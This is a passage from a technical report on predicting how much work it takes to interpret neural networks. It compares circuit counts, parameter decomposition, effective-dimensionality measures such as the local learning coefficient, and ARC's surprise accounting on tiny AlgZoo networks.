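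These numbers can differ enormously. Two neighbouring layers with a million features each have 10^12 possible connections between them. If each feature in the earlier layer strongly affects only 100 in the later one, 100 million of those connections are strong, and the circuit for a single behaviour might use 50. The number of circuits in the two layers depends on which behaviours one chooses to explain.

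### Two behaviours that share a head

Suppose a small language model has an attention head, H, that brings information about the previous word to the current position. After "The princess lost", H brings over the fact that the previous word was female, and an MLP called P uses it to predict "her". After "New York", H brings over "New", and an MLP called Q uses it to predict "City".

The model has two circuits of two components each, but they share one component, so there are only three in total. If each component takes ten hours to explain, multiplying the number of circuits by their size gives an estimate of 40 hours, when the work should take 30. The error grows with the number of behaviours. Twenty behaviours that each combine H with its own MLP involve 21 components, not 40. Sharing H saves less work if H works slightly differently in each case and someone has to check every one.

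The number of circuits also depends on how researchers define the tasks. Someone who studies "using the previous word" would find one circuit with three components, while someone who treats "her" and "his" as separate tasks might find three circuits.

The circuit also depends on how much error researchers allow. Say the full model gives "her" a probability of 60%, which falls to 55% without P and to 10% without H. A researcher who accepts a loss of ten percentage points would leave out P and keep only H, while one who accepts a loss of only one point would keep both.

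### Circuits found by hand and by search

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has the same ambiguity. Its 26 heads fall into seven classes, such as heads that detect a repeated name and heads that copy a name to the output. The researchers measured how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that. A circuit with about half as many heads came within 0.1.

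By that measure, the smaller circuit is better. But the smaller circuit leaves out the backup heads, which take over when others fail, so Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two behaving alike. The 26 heads in the larger circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between the larger circuit and the model. A search for the worst subsets found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original preference, so the larger circuit was still incomplete. Wang and colleagues also skipped some checks on individual heads for lack of time.

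In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divide a circuit study into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, choose the units to study, and then remove as many connections as they can without losing the behaviour. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it substitutes information from a different prompt and runs the model again. If the model's predictions get worse by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. On the task of producing a later year, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

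The size of a circuit depends largely on the threshold the researcher chooses. In the name task, ACDC found the heads that lower the right name's score only when the threshold was very small. Size also depends on the unit counted, since the hand-made circuit for that task has 26 heads and 1,041 connections.

ACDC runs the model once for each connection it tests. Larger models have more connections to test, and each run takes longer. Pythia-70m, a small language model, has 6 layers of 8 heads, while Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16. By a rough count, the larger model has 60 times as many possible connections, and each run takes at least 20 times as much computation, so testing every connection would take more than a thousand times as much. Newer methods avoid most of this computation by estimating the importance of every component at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds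 to small changes. People still have to work out what the components that remain do.

That last part seems to be harder to scale. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small, matches the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Standard techniques worked at this size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that directly affect the output. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list. But when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

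In 2025, Anthropic published work on circuit tracing, which builds circuits from features. Researchers replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. For one prompt at a time, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output. They removed the weak influences and grouped related features by hand. Anthropic estimated that it takes a person a few hours to understand the resulting circuit, even for a prompt of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues, who led the case studies, reported that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

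If "a few hours" means three, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours, including the failed attempts. Studying 10,000 prompts would take one person 15 working years and produce about 2,500 explanations. Many of these would share features, so later ones should take less time. But satisfying insight falls far short of full understanding. Bushnaq and colleagues, who use similar graphs, point out that these show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

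### One task, many possible circuits

Most automated methods average importance scores over many prompts and return a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model handles every prompt the same way. If a model computes short sums one way and long sums another, the average blends the two, and no step in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

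In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how much circuits vary between prompts and between tasks. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each prompt, they took the 10% of components with the highest importance scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts.

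When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, a task's circuit typically covered 89% of the components selected for any one prompt. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific, since removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. But they typically covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a given prompt. Circuits made of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results.

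With large components, an explanation of one task covers most of the components used in the next, though a single MLP can do many different things. With neurons, almost every prompt seems to need a new explanation. A forecast based on circuit count could therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on which unit is used to define the circuits.

Li and Subramani also compared two ways of scoring importance. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits from one of the methods for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

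A model doesn't necessarily use the same algorithm for two tasks whose circuits share components. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for the name task and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads. The earlier researchers took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But some components may appear in both circuits simply because the model needs them for almost every task.

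### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A strict definition of a circuit can reduce the ambiguity, for instance the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. But a computer that tested a million sets per second would need more than 36,000 years to check every subset of 60 neurons.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid checking every subset. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many circuit-finding problems are intractable for networks made only of MLP layers. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Many of the problems stay hard even when some properties of the network or circuit are small, or when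 an approximate answer is enough.

These are worst-case results. One exceptionally difficult family of networks is enough to make a problem intractable, and the networks that training produces may be much easier. Researchers can also accept a circuit that isn't the smallest. ACDC finishes in a reasonable time because it checks each connection only once, but it may miss a smaller circuit as a result. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also proved that some less ambitious questions about circuits have efficient solutions.

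The proofs therefore can't be used to estimate how many hours GPT-2 small will take. If the conjecture holds, they do rule out a general method that is always fast and always finds the smallest circuit. A researcher who uses a fast method has to check its results on each network, as Wang and colleagues did when they searched for damaging subsets.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition is a way to count mechanisms without first choosing a list of tasks. Sharkey explained on AXRP the 2025 version, which he developed with Braun, Bushnaq and others. The method treats a network's parameters as one long list of numbers and splits it into components, which are lists of the same length that add up to the original. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be simple. Without the simplicity condition, a single component identical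 to the whole network would satisfy the other conditions.

Training first runs the network with all its components and estimates which ones influenced the output most. It then runs the network again with only those components and adjusts them so that the second output matches the first. Over many inputs, each component should come to represent one mechanism.

Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, 10,000 components would contain 1.2 trillion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less memory because it uses subcomponents, the pieces of weight matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues later counted. Each piece is rank-one, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, storing each piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4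 million.

The distance network from the start of this report shows how the number of pieces can depend on the rules. Its input weights form a matrix with the rows (1, −1) for neuron A and (−1, 1) for neuron B. A single rank-one piece can represent the whole matrix, because the second row is the first multiplied by −1. Two pieces with one row each also work. Only A's piece is then needed when x is larger, and only B's when y is larger. Both versions use one piece per input, so a penalty on the number of pieces used per input doesn't favor either.

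Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in language models, where some subcomponents combined two unrelated computations, one for positive values and one for negative. They added a penalty on frequent use, proportional to s × log2(1 + s) for a subcomponent used on s inputs. For 100 inputs, half with x larger and half with y larger, this formula gives 666 for a single subcomponent and a total of 567 for two separate ones. The penalty therefore favours two subcomponents, where the earlier rules would have accepted one.

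### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues' full decomposition of their small language model had 9,972 subcomponents in use, more than the 6,500 to 7,000 in their comparison of different allowances, so the total still seems to depend on the cut-off or other details of the run. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token. Using only those each token needed, it predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training, so the decomposition falls well short of accounting for all the model's performance.

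Researchers can also use subcomponents as the parts of a circuit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction with all the others switched off. They found a set of six, which raised the probability to 89.5%. The six formed two paths, one carrying the information that "princess" is female and the other detecting that a pronoun may follow the verb "lost".

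This simple explanation is incomplete because the six subcomponents can produce the right word but can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. The researchers tested it by leaving some of the other subcomponents partly or fully on. When an algorithm chose the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%.

When Bushnaq and colleagues required the circuit to withstand such tests, it grew to 150 subcomponents. Even then, the worst combination lowered the probability to 44.3%. They didn't try to explain all 150. The equivalent circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first circuit. The two circuits therefore contain 215 different subcomponents to explain, although their sizes add up to 310.

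The test's strictness thus changed the circuit's size 25-fold. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict it should be. If the test is too lenient, explanations of single prompts may contradict one another when combined. If it is too strict, the algorithm can add up tiny, irrelevant effects until they change the output, and the circuit then has to include parts that the model hardly uses.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the work by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaving the rest as one undivided remainder. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had applied the ordinary method to isolated prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey found that pieces obtained this way had unpredictable effects on other text, so they also trained on a sample of ordinary text.

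They also tested the method on the same 67-million-parameter model using CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model built only from these subcomponents handled CSS fairly well but failed on other languages.

Given two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. One reason for the difference is that the targeted method can merge parts that always work together on the chosen inputs, even if they work separately elsewhere. A narrow task therefore gives a small count partly because the method counts these merged parts as one.

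Small counts can still be useful. In a larger model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its other predictions hardly changed. But because the method keeps as few parts as possible, it may leave out backup mechanisms, and early tests suggest that the CSS decomposition missed some. Someone trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model would need to find these backups too.

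### Circuit count and the four tests

Nobody can look up the number of circuits in a model, and sampling doesn't help much because there is no complete list of behaviours to sample from. The size of one circuit is easier to estimate, since gradient methods can quickly score the components for a chosen behaviour. Counting subcomponents requires a full decomposition, which is a large part of the work of understanding the model.

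Circuits mostly stay the same when someone rewrites a network without changing its output. Dead neurons don't affect the output, so a method that tests effects will leave them out, and rescaling the weights shouldn't change what happens when a component is removed. Duplicates are more of a problem. If someone replaces a head with two copies that each produce half its output, removing either copy does less damage, and both might fall below the threshold for inclusion.

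Several studies allow a rough comparison of circuit size in smaller and larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits for the same task in several Pythia models. The circuits kept 29–32% of connections in Pythia-70m and 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4b. The larger model has about 60 times as many possible connections, so its circuits would still contain about six times as many connections as the smaller model's. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) gives circuit sizes for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their two Python prompts on models of two sizes.

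| Models compared | Growth in parameters | Growth in circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b | 20 times | About 6 times (connections) |
| GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B, on WinoGrande | About 9 times | 2 times (connections) |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey's two models | 3 times, not counting embeddings | 3.2 times (subcomponents) |

In the first two comparisons, circuits grew much more slowly than models. This is encouraging for explaining a fixed set of behaviours, but the circuits were not equally good. The Pythia-1.4b circuits' predictions differed from the full model's about twice as much as the Pythia-70m circuits' did. The WinoGrande circuit preserved 86% of the behaviour in GPT-2 Large and 81% in Llama-7B. Circuits of equal quality would probably have grown more. The comparisons also leave out the new behaviours that larger models learn, and none of them measures how long it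 took people to understand the circuits.

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are hard to compare across architectures, because one head in one design may do what several do in another. Subcomponents are more promising, since parameter decomposition can split any weight matrix in the same way, but researchers have published full decompositions only for small models. The number of parts needed for one behaviour also depends on training, as the models with few connections per neuron suggest.

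## Effective dimensionality

The size of a circuit depends on which parts researchers choose to count. Measures of effective dimensionality avoid that choice by estimating how many independent directions a network uses, either in its weights or in its activations. A direction in the weights is a way of changing parameters together in fixed proportions, such as raising one by 2 whenever another falls by 1.

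At least four quantities share this name or a similar one, and they can give opposite forecasts.

### Two weights and one condition

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a, then multiplies the result by a weight b, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Any weights with ab = 1 will work, such as a = b = 1 or a = 2 and b = 0.5. The network has two parameters, but the task constrains only their product.

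Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, call this number the intrinsic dimension. It is the number of parameters, D, minus the number of dimensions, s, of the set of solutions:

intrinsic dimension = D − s

Here the solutions form a curve, which has one dimension, so the intrinsic dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where the parameters in each group must add up to a given total. The solutions have 990 dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

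Nobody can calculate s for a realistic network, so Li and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension by experiment. They gave a network random starting weights θ₀, generated a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and trained only a list of d numbers, t:

weights = θ₀ + P × t

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" describes a way to train a network by adjusting only d numbers, each of which moves all the weights at once in a fixed random pattern. The researchers increased d until the network did 90% as well as one trained normally. Their network for recognizing handwritten digits has 199,210 parameters, but training 750 numbers was enough to reach that level.

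Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the same method to fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a language model to a task, starting from trained weights instead of random ones. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, but training just 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of its normal performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

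### Steep and flat directions

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, used an older measure based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the error that training minimizes). Its eigenvalues λ_i show how sharply the loss curves in different directions around the trained weights:

effective dimension = sum of λ_i / (λ_i + z)

The researcher chooses the cut-off z. A direction with curvature much larger than z adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one with curvature much smaller than z adds nearly 0. For curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 and a cut-off of 1, the effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 2.41. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raises the effective dimension to 2.99.

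Maddox and colleagues tested how moving the weights along flat directions affects a classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving them a long way along the 500 flattest directions did not change any classifications. Moving them about 100 times less along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

The measure depends on how the weights are scaled. If the two-weight network has a loss of (ab − 1)², its curvatures at a = b = 1 are 4 and 0, so a cut-off of 1 gives an effective dimension of 0.80. At a = 2 and b = 0.5, the curvatures are 8.5 and 0, and the effective dimension is 0.89, although the network computes the same function. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterization.

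### Measuring volume

Curvature can also mislead when the loss rises very slowly at first along a direction, because the second derivative may be zero even though the direction matters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure that handles this case, based on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

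They consider the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks with the tolerance ε as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1. With a loss of w₁² × w₂⁴, it is 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter shrinks the volume to a sixteenth in the first case but only to half in the second. The second network's weights therefore need much less extra precision to meet the stricter tolerance.

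An ordinary constrained direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient, and a completely free one adds nothing. The two-weight network has a coefficient of 1/2 at every solution because smooth, reversible changes of variables do not affect the coefficient, as Lau and colleagues prove.

Mathematicians know exact values for only a few simple kinds of network. For others, Lau and colleagues use a program that makes many small random changes to the weights, with a pull towards low loss and towards the starting point:

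estimate = nβ × (average loss of the sampled networks − loss of the trained network)

The setting nβ controls the strength of the pull towards low loss. The estimates closely matched the known values for networks that had no nonlinear functions and up to 100 million parameters. For ordinary networks, where the true values are unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to compare closely related models.

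### Directions in the activations

The participation ratio uses activations instead of weights. Researchers record activations on many inputs, find the perpendicular directions along which they vary without correlation, and measure the variance v_i along each:

participation ratio = (sum of v_i)² / (sum of v_i²)

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or 1.22, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

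This ratio can't exceed the number of entries in the activation, so it misses superposition. The three features from the start of this report, spaced 120 degrees apart, have a participation ratio of 2 if each appears alone equally often. The ratio can also undercount weak directions. One direction with a variance of 100 and 99 directions with a variance of 1 give a ratio of only 3.9, even if the network relies on all 100.

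The measures also differ widely in cost:

| Measure | Value for the two-weight network | Work needed for a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | Many training runs; Aghajanyan and colleagues tried 100 values of d with four learning rates each |
| Hessian effective dimension | 0.80 or 0.89 | Calculating the largest eigenvalues, often about 100 |
| Local learning coefficient | 0.5 | About 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics card for a model with 6.9 billion parameters |
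| Participation ratio | 1 | Running the network on a sample of inputs |

### From few directions to a short description

The case for these measures refines the manual argument. If many directions in the weights make no difference, a description of the network can leave them out. A complete explanation could then be shorter than the parameter count suggests, and a shorter explanation should take less work to find.

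Li and colleagues' digit network takes up 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793 when stored as the 750 trained numbers and two random seeds, one to regenerate the starting weights and one to regenerate P.

For the local learning coefficient, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derived a link to the precision that each weight needs. For a network with d parameters and a loss tolerance ε, the main term is

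bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log2(1/ε)

Multiplying by d gives a total of λ × log2(1/ε) bits. At a tolerance ε of 1/1,024, a coefficient λ of 1,000 corresponds to 10,000 bits, regardless of the parameter count.

They tested the link on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training. They rounded each checkpoint's weights to a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Checkpoints with higher coefficients needed more levels. Within each model, a straight line fitted a large range of checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

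This is good evidence that the estimates track something connected with compression, but it is weaker than it looks from the R². Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits. The coefficient also rises during training, and the number of levels looks much the same when plotted against training steps instead. Another quantity that rises steadily during training might therefore fit nearly as well.

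Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the loss changed too erratically for a useful comparison. They also allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of every correct token by 0.61. That is far too large a drop to leave out of a full explanation.

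A bigger problem is that the estimates were only in the hundreds for all these models, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. By their formula, a coefficient of 500 and a tolerance of 1/1,024 correspond to 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes, whereas a model with 6.9 billion parameters could hold about 1.7 gigabytes of facts at Allen-Zhu and Li's storage rate.

The sampling settings may explain part of the discrepancy. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks' loss averaged 3.3 higher than the trained model's. That is more than six times the tolerance in the rounding test, so the samples included badly damaged networks. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that standard sampling in Pythia-1B moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed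 the model's predictions.

### Short descriptions that don't help

Even an accurate measure of compressibility wouldn't show whether anyone could understand the compressed version. In Li and colleagues' digit network, each of the 750 numbers controls a random mixture of all 199,210 weights, and none of those numbers stands for a pen stroke or a step in recognizing a digit. A researcher would have to regenerate the full set of weights and study those to find out how the network works.

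The researcher also could not study an ordinary network with 750 parameters instead. Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks normally, and at most levels of performance even the best of them needed more parameters than training in a random subspace did. Random-subspace training also produces a different network from normal training, so an explanation of one may be false of the other.

The low figures are for reaching 90% of a normally trained network's performance. When Li and colleagues required equal performance, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as the parameter count. Full understanding has to account for the last 10% of performance, so the low figures may not apply to it.

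A high intrinsic dimension doesn't mean that a network is hard to explain, either. Li and colleagues assigned random labels to 50,000 images of digits and trained a network to memorize them. This took 190,000 numbers, about 250 times as many as the same design needed for the real labels. A complete explanation would mostly be a long list of images and labels, which a researcher could produce by running the network, as with the table of invented biographies.

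A network with a short description can still be very hard to explain. Suppose a 20-line program and a 64-bit seed generate all of a network's weights. The program and seed describe the network completely, but a researcher with only the weights may see nothing but noise. Even someone who knew the program and could test a billion seeds a second would need up to 585 years to find the right one. Trained networks don't come from such programs, but the example shows that the length of the shortest description doesn't limit the time needed to find it.

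### Larger models need fewer numbers

Aghajanyan and colleagues' measurements are an even more direct problem for anyone who wants to predict effort from intrinsic dimension. They estimated how many numbers each of four models needed for two tasks, recognizing sentences with the same meaning and recognizing questions with the same meaning:

| Model | Sentence pairs | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
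| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The "Large" versions have more parameters but need fewer numbers for each task. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend across a wider range of models. They also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch, measured it every 10,000 steps, and found that the number needed for each task kept falling. If the effort of understanding a model followed this measure, models would become easier to understand as they grew and learned more.

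Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the dimension as the length of a task's description, given what the model has already learned about language. On this interpretation the trend makes sense, because the description can be shorter when the model has learned more. But a short description doesn't make what the model has learned any easier to explain. The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large leave out the 355 million parameters they modify, so at most they might help predict the work of explaining what fine-tuning changed.

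The other measures don't consistently rise with size either. Li and colleagues compared 20 digit-recognition networks and found that their intrinsic dimensions differed by a factor of only 1.33, although their parameter counts differed by a factor of 24. Maddox and colleagues found that wider networks had lower Hessian effective dimensions once they fitted the training data almost perfectly. This may mean that wider networks are more accurate on new data, which the researchers wanted to predict, but we can infer little from it about how easily a person could follow the networks' calculations.

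The measures can also move in opposite directions during training. The local learning coefficient rose as most of the Pythia models trained, while the fine-tuning dimension fell as RoBERTa-Base trained. The first trend would suggest that training makes a model harder to understand, and the second that training makes it easier.

### Following a model through training

The local learning coefficient may be more useful for deciding where to look. Barez and colleagues describe developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's mechanisms form during training. A change in the coefficient can reveal a new stage even when the loss shows little sign of one. Lau and colleagues mention a study that used it to detect stages in how language models learn to use information from their prompts. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) also uses it as the main tool for following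 small networks as they learn to sort.

Tracking the local learning coefficient during training could save effort by narrowing the search. If the coefficient changes sharply between two checkpoints, a researcher can compare the network at those checkpoints instead of searching the whole finished model. Researchers can also estimate the coefficient for a single component. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that used these per-component estimates to study how attention heads specialize.

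Ji and colleagues tested how closely such measures match a known circuit. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They first used ablations and other standard methods to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs. They then measured the geometry around all 144 of the model's heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

In the final model, components with higher estimated coefficients also tended to matter more when ablated (rank correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

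Ji and colleagues also compared changes over time in each component's total curvature with changes in its ablation effect. The typical correlation was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's ablation effects with the median for the whole model. Most of the correlation therefore came from changes that the whole model shared, rather than changes specific to each component.

Curvature also did not reflect how heads back one another up. In the first layer, removing all eight heads together did far more damage than the separate removals combined. Changes in the heads' combined curvature correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing them together. Backup heads made the name circuit in GPT-2 small much harder to study, and a forecast based on total curvature would not account for that kind of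 difficulty.

### Effective dimensionality and the four tests

Researchers can estimate all four measures before they understand a network, and even the slower estimates take little time compared with months of human work. But the results depend on choices such as the performance threshold, the cut-off z, the sampling settings and the text. A team would have to fix these choices in advance to compare networks fairly.

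In theory, the local learning coefficient does better on the rewriting test than any count of parameters or neurons. Rescaling doesn't change it, and a dead neuron adds only free directions, which count as zero. Dead neurons don't affect the Hessian measure or the participation ratio either, but rescaling can affect both. Suppose two neurons vary equally and independently, so the participation ratio is 2. Doubling one neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output, but it lowers the ratio to 1.47.

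There is least evidence that the measures rise with effort within one family of models. Fine-tuning dimension falls with size, intrinsic dimension hardly changed across the digit networks, and the Hessian measure was lower in wider networks. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are hard to compare across model sizes because the best sampling settings may differ. None of these studies recorded how long anyone took to understand a network, so the link between the measures and effort depends on the doubtful argument from compression.

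Intrinsic dimension can be compared across architectures because the random method works on any trainable network. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of an image, needed 290 numbers for the digit task, compared with 750 for the ordinary network. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the same way in every image, the convolutional network needed 1,400 and the ordinary one still needed 750. The measure therefore shows how well a design suits a task. But a network that made a simulated human walk needed 700, and its closeness to the ordinary digit network's 750 doesn't establish that the two would take about the same time to explain.

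## Small networks that researchers have tried to explain completely

Very few networks have an explanation complete enough to test these predictors. The best candidates are tiny networks that do simple tasks with numbers. Researchers have tried to explain some of these completely and can say how much they explained.

### Counting surprise

ARC's surprise accounting measures how surprising a network's performance still is to somebody who has the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

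total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on but doesn't justify, at one bit for each yes-or-no fact. The second is log2(1/p), where p is the probability that someone with the explanation would assign to what the network actually does.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only 0.415 bits, and the total falls to 107.25. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other. Checking this adds another 22 bits but removes all the remaining surprise, because the OR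 of a statement and its negation is always true, so the total falls to 23 bits.

ARC calls an explanation full when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced the network. Picking one network out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of selection, and training is the same kind of selection from far more networks. A lookup table can count as a full explanation if no other explanation has less surprise.

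ARC also uses an easier test, in which researchers estimate the network's accuracy from its structure and compare the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a structural estimate, given suitable advice about the network, can always do at least as well as sampling. *Competing with sampling* adds that the explanation may be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will be using it. ARC's standard for full understanding is therefore stricter than most about completeness but less strict about human readability.

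### From 10 parameters to 432

The three AlgZoo networks that ARC studied most closely read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest number. In a list of two, the second-largest is the smaller number.

The 10-parameter network handles lists of two. Its neurons use max(0, ·) and have no biases, so the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive constants. The network is right whenever this has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. ARC counted the surprise of its explanation like this:

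| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are equal to within 1 part in 2^11, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Because a₀ and a₁ are not exactly equal in the last two wedges, the network gives wrong answers in a thin slice of the plane. The slice contains about one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

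The ten weights take up 320 bits at four bytes each, so they can contain at most 320 bits of selection. ARC thinks the real amount is plausibly about 40 bits, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. Even the clearest success in the collection therefore depends on a reasonable estimate rather than a measurement.

Checking wedges one by one soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC therefore used approximate symmetries for the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling, though ARC is less sure that this explanation is complete.

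For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead. Five of its 16 neurons have only a few strong connections, and they keep track of maximums. For example, after the network has read 3, 8 and 5, their approximate values are:

| Neuron | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one | 8 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number minus the latest | 3 |
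| 6 | The same, ignoring the second-latest number | 0 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third-latest number | 3 |

If we ignore the 8, the result changes from 3 to 0. So 8 must be the largest number, and the latest number, 5, must be the largest of the rest.

ARC's hand-built network extends this idea to all ten positions, but it needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, and most of the 11 that ARC couldn't explain have many strong connections. ARC's descriptions of the other five are only approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complex.

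Running the network on about 450 random lists is enough to measure its accuracy to within roughly one percentage point. Each run takes 2,880 multiplications, so all the runs together take about 1.3 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Even so, matching sampling by working from the weights is hard enough that ARC would consider it a major breakthrough.

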